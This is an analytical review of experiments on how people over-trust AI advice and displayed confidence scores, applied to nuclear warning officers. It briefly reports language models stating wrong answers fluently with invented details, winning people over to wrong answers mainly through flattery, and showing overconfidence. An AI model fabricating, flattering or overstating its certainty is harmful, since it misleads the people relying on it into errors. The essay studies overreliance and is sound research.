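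Participants' estimates of what they could do alone did not change, although they should have risen if participants had mistaken the AI's skill for their own. Participants raised their estimate of the AI instead, and ended up overrating it by about four problems, slightly more than they overrated their own assisted score. Like the puzzle results, this suggests that much of their excess confidence came from overrating the AI.

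The experiment doesn't rule out that people confused the AI's skill with their own, because separate questions about each may have prompted them to distinguish the two. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. An officer who uses an AI every day for years could also lose track of what she knows without it, and a 42-minute test is unlikely to reveal that.

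These estimates also don't show how much overconfidence the AI caused, because all 246 participants used it. They expected to solve about two more problems without AI than the earlier sample had solved, so they may already have been overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in a second experiment with 452 people, those with AI still overestimated themselves substantially. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers had promised participants extra pay for judging their performance accurately.

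People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. This is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that technical knowledge alone would protect an operator.

### Does fluent advice sound more certain?

People may overestimate an AI partly because of how it writes. The model Step 3.5 Flash stated most of its wrong answers without hedging and often added invented details. One answer wrongly said that the actress Monica Bellucci played a character and drove an Alfa Romeo. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that such fluency may lead people to deliberate less, but they never varied the wording, so they can't separate its effect from that of simple trust in AI.

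*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI output lacks the delays, stumbles and rephrasing that people use to judge how sure a speaker is. The paper's experiment did not test this argument, because the AI and human predictions were both printed on cards and so both lacked these cues. The 295 participants saw 80 faces, half of them synthetic, with predictions that supposedly came from either an AI or humans and were right half the time. Participants' answers matched the AI's prediction on 48.4 faces and the human one on 46.9, a difference that was not significant.

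In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for an assigned answer to questions about science, logic and probability. A text conversation with a model persuaded people substantially more than a hint that only named the answer. When the study compared models with human advisers, people followed the models 83% of the time and other participants 65% of the time.

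That could be an effect of fluency, but a model may also argue and answer objections better than another volunteer. The arguments did not reliably lead people to the truth. When participants received no feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Jones and colleagues found that flattery, which has nothing to do with how certain a model sounds, was the tactic most associated with success. To isolate the effect of fluency, a researcher would have to give people the same wrong answer with the same reasons and vary only whether the wording is smooth or hesitant.

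### From quizzes to warning officers

A warning officer may not be able to decline to give a verdict. If her procedures allow only "attack" or "no attack", her report will omit any doubt she has, whether or not she uses an AI. But officers in a crisis can often do something close to saying "I don't know", such as waiting for a second sensor or reporting that the evidence is inconclusive. If AI advice leads them to stop using those options, the film results would matter a great deal. Nobody has tested this in a crisis simulation that offers such an option.

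The stakes are also very different from ten cents. If wrongly reporting an attack were 99 times as bad as correctly reporting one is good, the formula above would require 99% certainty, and an officer who was 76% sure should not report an attack. The real calculation is harder, because staying silent during a real attack also does harm. But people don't necessarily demand much more certainty when the stakes are high. Tao's participants mostly launched a simulated nuclear strike once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%.

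Results from an AI that was nearly always wrong may still apply to a carefully built warning system. Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the times it reports one. Suppose a system examines 10,000 suspicious events, only one of which is a real attack, and raises a false alarm for one in a thousand of the others. It will raise about ten false alarms for one true one. If the officer knows that most alarms are false, she has an advantage over the film participants, who had little reason to suspect that the AI was usually wrong.

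She should also have evidence of her own. The film participants had only their memories, so many had little to check the AI's answer against. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are a closer comparison because anyone could check the AI's answer by working through the problem. Even so, when people consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, they accepted it most of the time.

Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure, which is severe in nuclear warning. In their second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people under the limit didn't consult the AI more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3% and 74.6%). They did worse mainly because they solved fewer puzzles themselves. A frightened officer might react differently, but these results give little support to the idea that a deadline alone makes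 people defer to a machine.

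## Does it matter whether the AI is described as well tested?

In the quiz and puzzle experiments, much of people's excess confidence seemed to come from overrating the AI. One obvious remedy is to give people a reliability description, which covers an aid's testing or accuracy, before they use it. Horowitz and Kahn tried two such descriptions on 9,000 adults who had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to West Point cadets. The description barely affected how often the adults in the first study changed their answers, but cadets changed theirs almost twice as often when they read that the aid was well tested. Neither study asked people how confident they were.

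### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries in 2022 and published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

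Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five clear pictures without a time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

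In about eight rounds out of nine, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the recommendation was right, and what participants read about the adviser's testing. In the remaining rounds, participants read that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer was final. Nobody had a chance to change an answer without getting advice, so it is unclear how many people would have done so anyway.

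One description stated that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". The other stated that it was "still undergoing testing and being trained" for the task. Horowitz and Kahn call these the "high confidence" and "low confidence" treatments. The labels refer only to the description, not to a percentage displayed with each recommendation or to how sure the participant felt. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) misreads these labels when it reports that cadets looked at "the tool's own confidence indicators", which the tool did not have.

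The researchers randomly decided whether each recommendation was right, so advisers were right about half the time under both descriptions. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, as with Holbrook's robot. Participants had no way of knowing that the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one.

### Fewer than two extra switches per hundred rounds

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the better description raised switching by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and by 1.6 points when it was a human. With about 40,000 AI-advised rounds, even a small effect is easy to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI figure runs from roughly 1 to 2.5 points.

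These rates include rounds when the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. An adviser that is right at random disagrees half the time, however good the participant is. If every switch followed a disagreement, people switched in about 46% of disagreements, and the better description added about 3.4 percentage points. That is still a small effect, given that one description presented the system as tested and the other as unfinished.

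The wording may partly explain this, since it gave no accuracy figure and a system "still undergoing testing" could already be very good. The description also changed from round to round, so people in a hurry could easily have skipped it. A stated figure might have had more effect. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues on predicting the outcomes of speed dates, in which people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed.

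The effect of testing also depended on people's existing trust in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn scored from seven statements, such as whether AI is exciting, sinister or more accurate than humans. People with below-average trust paid little attention to how well tested the AI was, while people with above-average trust switched their answers substantially more often when the AI was described as well tested. Evidence of good testing may therefore do little to persuade people who already distrust AI.

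The effect of the AI label depended on whether advisers were described as well tested. People followed the human analyst most often when advisers were described that way, but followed the AI more when advisers were described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained person. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label but relied on it just as much.

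### Practice scores as a substitute for self-confidence

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that self-confident people switch less. They used the number of correct practice answers to measure self-confidence, reasoning that feedback had shown people how well they could do the task. They did not ask participants how good they thought they were. People who got no practice answers right switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got all five right.

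But skilled people have good reason to switch less, whatever their self-confidence, because they are more likely to be right when they disagree with an adviser. Skill could also determine whether the description matters. Suppose participants assume that a well-tested AI is right 80% of the time and an unfinished one 60% of the time. Someone who is guessing should then follow either AI, while someone who is right 70% of the time should follow only the well-tested one. The results fit this pattern somewhat, since people with the highest practice scores switched in about 20% of rounds with the well-tested AI and 16% with the unfinished one, while people with low scores switched about equally often for both. But the low scorers weren't applying the rule consistently, or they would have switched at nearly every disagreement.

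The practice score is also a noisy measure of skill. People averaged 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 they would get by guessing, even though the practice pictures were clear and nobody was rushed. Judging by the published average and spread, luck alone would produce about four-fifths of the variation in scores. One guesser in 32 would get all five right and appear highly skilled.

How accurately people judge their own ability can also affect how much they rely on AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on AI. To find out whether self-confidence had this effect in the aircraft task, a researcher would have to ask participants to predict their scores and then compare people with equal skill but different predictions.

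### The proposed curve of AI knowledge and reliance

Horowitz and Kahn's main theory is that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people's background in AI increases. They predict that people who know nothing about AI will distrust it. People who know a little will rely on it too much, because they think they understand it but don't recognise its limits. People who know a lot will rely on it about as much as its performance warrants. The theory draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

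They measured background with an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news, counted for two-fifths. Experience with programming and AI applications counted for another two-fifths, and two quiz questions counted for the rest. The table gives the predicted share of AI-advised rounds in which people switched.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
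|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Switching rises and then falls on every measure, but the evidence for the fall is weaker than the table suggests. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions completely correctly, so the top of the knowledge curve is based on few people. On the combined index, the published estimates give 16% only for someone who scores almost 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At 0.86, the curve gives about 19%, close to where it started.

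The curve's shape also depends on the type of curve the researchers fitted. The theory predicts that it should level off at the end, but they used a curve with one bend, which can only rise and then fall. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, although three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the average score of 0.23, and then level off, which fits the theory better. People with the most AI background probably do switch less than people with a moderate amount, but the exact shape is uncertain.

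It is also hard to say where on the curve people relied on the AI too little or too much. The advice was random and most participants were probably little better than guessers, so switching more often would barely have reduced their accuracy. The rates show who relied on the AI more, but calling this "aversion" or "over-reliance" requires a standard for how much reliance was appropriate, which the experiment did not provide.

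Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people with low practice scores, the share of AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People with more background may have been better at recognising good advice, or their first answers may have been wrong more often. If people follow random advice indiscriminately, 50% of their switches will correct a mistake when half their first answers are wrong, and 70% will when seven in ten are wrong. Comparing people whose first answers were equally accurate would separate the two explanations.

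Knowledge of AI wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between people could also explain the curve. In *Bias in the Loop*, attitudes to AI were a better predictor than demographic factors of how well people reviewed its suggestions. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than people who favoured automation. Knowledge may help mainly when it makes people sceptical, and sceptics with no technical background might do just as well.

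### The same task at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets from a compulsory international relations course. They emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets and the public were close in age, at about 22 or 23 on average, but differed in many other ways. Cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index, compared with 0.25 for the public, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce.

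Cadets responded to the description, and the public hardly did. For both groups, the rates below combine AI and human advisers.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Published switching rate, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Published switching rate, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Sum of the two | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| Published overall switching rate | 14% | 23% |
| Probable rates within each description | about 17% and 9% | about 23% and 23% |

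The published rates look contradictory, because an overall rate of 14% can't be the average of 8.5% and 4.6%. Kahn and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that they divided the number of switches under each description by the number of rounds with advice under both descriptions. If so, the two rates should add up to the overall rate, as they do for the public and nearly do for the cadets. Since each description appeared in about half the rounds, the rate within each description would be about twice the published one.

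If this reading is right, describing the AI as well tested raised cadets' switching rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points in the nine-country survey. Under either reading, cadets switched almost twice as often when the AI was described as well tested.

The cadets' published rates did not differ significantly between AI advisers (6.5%) and human advisers (6.1%). The cadets showed no sign of the aversion to AI advice that Israeli personnel showed in the targeting study.

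### Errors out of how many rounds?

Kahn and colleagues then looked for automation bias, which they counted as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made this error 20 times and the public 143 times, but the rate depends on which rounds are included in the total.

| Rounds counted | Cadets | Matched public |
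|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those with wrong AI advice (predicted rates) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only wrong advice after a right first answer (illustration) | about 10% | about 35% |

The first row divides the errors by 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public. The error was impossible in about half of these rounds because the advice was correct. The second row comes from a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, so its rates are about twice as high. The regression also adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Comparing the cadets' 8.3% with the public's 9.0% would wrongly suggest that the two groups were almost equally prone to the error.

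Even the second row includes people who couldn't make the error, because anyone whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, therefore separately analyzes cases in which the participant's first answer disagreed with the AI. It measures, among other things, how often people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it.

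The table's third row gives the estimated error rate on this basis. Kahn and colleagues don't report how accurate first answers were in these rounds, so the estimate assumes they were as accurate as in the practice rounds. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than the published figures suggest, because they started with more right answers and lost fewer of them.

Cadets did better than the public in every calculation, but these calculations depend on only 20 cadet errors. In the regression, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's (95% confidence interval, about 20% to 80% lower).

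### Did both groups reject correct advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier AI-advised rounds, and members of the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that the two groups were about equally averse to algorithms, and that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

These figures probably count people who agreed with the AI from the start. Correct advice appeared in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and cadets supposedly rejected it in 229, or 89%. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong at least 89% of the time on the easier pictures, although they got 77% right in practice. The count makes sense if "rejecting" meant only "not switching". A cadet who answered "enemy", got the same correct answer from the AI and kept her answer would then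 count as averse to algorithms.

If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 199 of the cadets' 258 first answers were already right. Cadets would then have kept about 30 of the other 59 or so, rejecting correct advice roughly half the time. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80% for the public. It also implies that the public gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, which is odd enough to make these exact numbers doubtful. But it shows that two nearly equal published rates could be consistent with a large difference. Kahn and colleagues recorded every first answer, so the original data could settle the question.

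### Are the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have "better calibrated" trust in AI, meaning that the cadets' expectations of a system match its actual accuracy. The experiment doesn't measure this, because nobody asked participants how often they expected the AI to be right. It doesn't measure the calibration of decision confidence either, because participants never rated their certainty. Participants might have become much surer of their decisions when the AI agreed with them, especially if they had read that it was well tested.

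The strongest evidence for the claim is that cadets followed wrong advice less often. Their response to the description is harder to interpret. They had reason to follow an adviser more after reading that it had passed extensive tests, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets' trust therefore matched what they had read rather than how the adviser performed. With a real system, relying on the description in this way would help if it was accurate and do harm if it was not.

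### Training, skill or three more years of AI?

Defense One's headline attributes the cadets' results to training, but Kahn and colleagues tested cadets only once and acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. West Point does teach all cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". But it also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually careful. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

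Skill at the task may explain much of the difference. Unlike someone who is guessing, a cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject the AI's answer. In the nine-country survey, the description also mattered most to the people who did best in practice, so the cadets may have responded as other skilled people would. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a similar link in programming, where students who knew more about programming relied on an AI more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37).

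The regression still shows an advantage for the cadets after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill too roughly for the adjustment to remove the effect of skill. For example, it treats a cadet and a civilian who both got four out of five as equally skilled. The cadet came from a group that averages 77%, so her score probably reflects real skill, while the civilian came from a group that scored close to chance and was more likely to have been lucky.

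AI background did not significantly predict errors in the regression, and the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for it. This gives little support to the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. The regression tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors with background, so it doesn't refute the earlier curve.

The two surveys were also three years apart. The public answered before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets after AI chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is right, but people's expectations of an AI adviser could have changed a great deal. On balance, the 2022 public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets slightly disagreed. That might reflect West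 Point's teaching, or three years of hearing about chatbots that invent facts. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for nationality. Giving the task to American civilian students in 2025 would have removed both problems.

Expertise doesn't protect people from every kind of automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The West Point experiment couldn't detect such errors, because participants had to identify the aircraft before receiving any advice. A cadet who rarely gives up a right answer because of wrong advice might still miss an aircraft that the system never flagged.

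## Do numerical confidence scores keep people's certainty in line with the evidence?

Experiments show that people respond to the confidence an AI displays, but they respond to misleading scores as well as accurate ones. Even an accurate score can make people too sure of the judgements they make without the AI. These problems weaken the case for using confidence scores instead of reliability descriptions to reduce excess certainty. Scores seem better suited to this because each one covers a single judgement rather than the aid as a whole, so an officer can rely on the aid when it displays 95% and look again when it displays 55%.

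### What 87% should mean

Suppose a display labels an aircraft "hostile, 87%". If the score is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 aircraft that receive it are hostile. If only 70 are, the system is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are, it is underconfident.

Checking a score takes many cases, as it does with people's own estimates. Even with 100 aircraft that all scored 87%, luck alone could easily move the share of hostile ones by six or seven percentage points in either direction. An air force might collect that many cases in exercises, but there is no record of nuclear missile attacks to test a warning system against. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes similar obstacles to checking national security officials' judgements. Important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgements are often secret.

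A record without attacks can still expose some errors. If a system gave ten separate warnings at 87% and no attack followed any of them, the score was almost certainly far too high. Low scores are much harder to check. If a system correctly put the chance of an attack at 1% on 100 separate occasions, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no attacks. A hundred quiet outcomes hardly help to distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, although a government would treat the two very differently. A peaceful record also can't show what score the system would give during a real attack.

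### A 99% detector that is nearly always wrong

A score can be well calibrated in testing and badly wrong in use, because it depends on the base rate, the share of checks that involve an attack. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks without one. If one check in 10,000 involves an attack, a million checks include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks. Only about 1% of its alarms (99 of 10,098) are real.

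An alarm from this detector always multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, but the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate.

| Checks that involve an attack | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

If developers tested this detector on simulated data in which half the cases were attacks, 99% of its alarms would be right. They could honestly program the display to show 99% with every alarm. But if there were one attack per 10,000 checks, that figure would overstate the chance of an attack by 98 percentage points. To correct it, the developers would need the base rate of nuclear attacks, which nobody knows and which presumably rises during a crisis.

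A well-calibrated display would show about 1% with each alarm. An officer might dismiss such a low number, but that would also be a mistake, because the alarm has made an attack almost 100 times as likely. She should look for other evidence. If a second detector of the same quality also gave an alarm, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, the chance of an attack would rise to about 50%. But if both detectors were set off by sunlight on clouds, as the Soviet system was in 1983, the second alarm would barely raise the chance above 1%.

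Confidence scores from language models may also be unreliable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that the confidence a model states may be learned rhetoric instead of a reflection of its internal uncertainty, and that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised subjects. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) says these models are often overconfident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that training may contribute to this, because developers train the models on people's preferences and people prefer more certain answers.

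### Confident advice persuades, right or wrong

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when an AI's displayed confidence is right or wrong. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers displayed confidence in words because percentages are open to interpretation. One earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence, and another had treated it as medium.

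The AI's script gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles, making it about twice as accurate as people working alone, who had averaged 26% in a pilot study. Fregosi and colleagues called the AI's confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where it gave a right answer with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence. They called it miscalibrated on the seven where it gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence. The other five answers came with medium confidence.

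Accuracy rose between first and final answers by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval, 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). No group saw the advice without a confidence label, so the 20 points are the combined effect of the advice and the label.

The table shows how people relied on the AI. Each value is the odds of a harmful response divided by the odds of the helpful alternative, so a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

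| AI's displayed confidence | Giving up a right answer after wrong advice | Staying wrong despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Overconfident labels led people to accept more wrong advice. People were more than three times as likely to give up a right answer when the wrong advice came with high confidence as when it came with low confidence, though even then they kept their right answers more often than not. Underconfident labels led people to disregard good advice. When right advice came with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer stayed wrong.

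The study reports separate results for calibration and confidence level, but these largely reflect the same effect. Wrong advice with high confidence is miscalibrated by definition, so the published automation-bias figure for miscalibrated advice is also 0.46. People took advice more often when it came with high confidence, which helped them on the calibrated puzzles because the confidence labels there matched whether the advice was correct.

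Nobody in the experiment used a well-calibrated system, either. Every participant saw calibrated and miscalibrated labels mixed together from the same AI. Its high and low labels correctly indicated whether its answer was right on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. The experiment therefore can't show how people would use labels that had proved dependable over time. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty could have affected the results.

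Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the miscalibration, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87), so a few more high-confidence labels on the calibrated puzzles would be enough to produce the first difference. The researchers asked participants how sure they were before and after the advice, but published these ratings only as part of a combined measure of reliance. The published results therefore cover accuracy and reliance, but don't show whether people's certainty matched how often they were right.

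### Borrowing the AI's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, measured both accuracy and confidence. They asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each, such as age, education and occupation. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction on a scale from 51% to 100%.

Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated. In the second stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so each AI score could influence only their confidence in later predictions.

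Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's 80%. Some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, and others who had been less sure became surer. Judging by the published effect sizes, about 70% of the shift remained in the third stage, after the AI was gone. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them as an equal, or decided alone while they watched.

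Participants' own accuracy stayed at about 64%, so when their confidence moved towards 80%, it usually moved further from their accuracy. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but had lower confidence than the AI. If one of them is right 64% of the time, for example, and her confidence rises from 72% to 76%, her overconfidence grows from 8 to 12 percentage points. The shift helped the 25 overconfident people whose confidence was higher than the AI's, because it brought their confidence down. It could also help the 44 who were underconfident, as long as it didn't move their confidence past their accuracy.

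Feedback reduced the shift in people's confidence towards the AI's. Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by the third stage the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer significantly different from the gap at the start. The shift lasted among participants who got no feedback. Warning officers get almost no feedback on real attacks, so they may be especially likely to keep a level of confidence picked up from an AI.

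The AI's 80% figure accurately described its own predictions, and participants apparently erred by applying it to their own. Similar confidence could have been reasonable for decisions they made with the AI's help. When the AI acted as an adviser, people's final answers matched its answers 88% of the time, so between 68% and 92% of their final answers must have been right. Their average confidence in those answers was typically within about three points of the AI's 80%. The greater danger is that an operator used to a good system will be overconfident when it is offline or when she has to decide whether to overrule it. Among participants with an AI adviser, those with worse calibration tended to fail more often to take its correct advice (a correlation of 0.34).

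Every group saw an AI with the same average confidence, which weakens the evidence that people were following the AI's number. Some of the movement could have come from practice, or from unusually high and low ratings becoming less extreme over time. Showing some participants an AI that averaged 60% and others one that averaged 80% would give much stronger evidence.

### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots often express their certainty through wording alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now superseded. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

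Participants were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired at random with a wrong one, participants had given the right answer the higher probability only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the models' ordinary wording.

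When the wording did vary, people gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "sure". But longer explanations also raised their estimates, without making them any better at spotting wrong answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result from 28 people who tried to predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hedging in a long explanation could therefore lower people's confidence less than hedging in a short one.

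Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation based on selected responses, and nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording reliably followed its internal confidence.

The effect also depends on which part of an answer the uncertainty refers to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without lowering their confidence in their final answers. A single rating for the whole answer lowered that confidence, as did ratings for relations within the answer. But people shown the relation ratings also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because the ratings made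 checking seem unnecessary.

People interpret confidence scores differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that percentages, labels and source indicators had only small effects on how people judged a chatbot. Each person saw a single answer, so nobody could learn from experience how reliable the scores were.

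Verbal probability terms aren't automatically clearer than numbers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood these terms better when researchers had selected them using evidence of how people use them. People understood the official vocabularies of the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence less well.

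### Percentages for national security officials

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers for fear of making a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by the Islamic State group in Syria. Some saw the risks in words and others in percentages. The estimates came from human analysts and military planners, not from an AI.

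The percentages made officials more cautious about the raid. Among 199 officials, average support on a seven-point scale fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Percentages had no significant effect on overall support among the other 208 officials, who judged three different operations. But these officials were also less willing to back the raid when they read the version the first group had seen. Among 1,458 members of the public, percentages reduced support more generally.

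Friedman and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their decisions. Confidence was slightly higher with percentages, but the difference was not significant. People could therefore become more cautious without becoming noticeably less sure of their choice.

Simple arithmetic may explain some of the caution. In one version, the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and, if they were there, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The corresponding percentages, 65% and 80%, multiply to a 52% chance of success, which is lower than the wording may suggest. Only readers given the percentages could calculate this. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether officials weighed the risks more carefully or were reluctant to act on numbers.

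Officials were worse at producing percentages than at reading them. When officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. They also chose more extreme values, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. The more accurate half of the officials showed no significant difference.

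In the later study of 1,894 officials, Friedman found that statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. If officials' confidence moves towards an AI's, as participants' confidence did in the income experiment, an AI that usually displays 70% confidence might improve their calibration, while one that usually displays 95% would make it worse.

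### When a score would help in a crisis

A displayed probability can keep people's certainty in line with the evidence only if it is well calibrated for the cases where they see it. An air force could test aircraft-identification scores on known aircraft, in the mix its operators encounter. To test scores for nuclear warning, developers have to invent both the attacks and how often they occur. People can't tell from the screen whether an 87% score has been well tested, and Fregosi's participants followed the AI's high confidence even when it was misplaced.

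A range would show that the developers don't know the base rate. For the 99% detector, a display could read "0.1% to 9%", which covers base rates from one attack in 100,000 checks to one in 1,000. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish a judgement's probability from analysts' confidence in it in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, as does NATO's intelligence doctrine. A single percentage leaves out the analysts' confidence. A range might not restrain a frightened official, however, because she might look only at the upper end.

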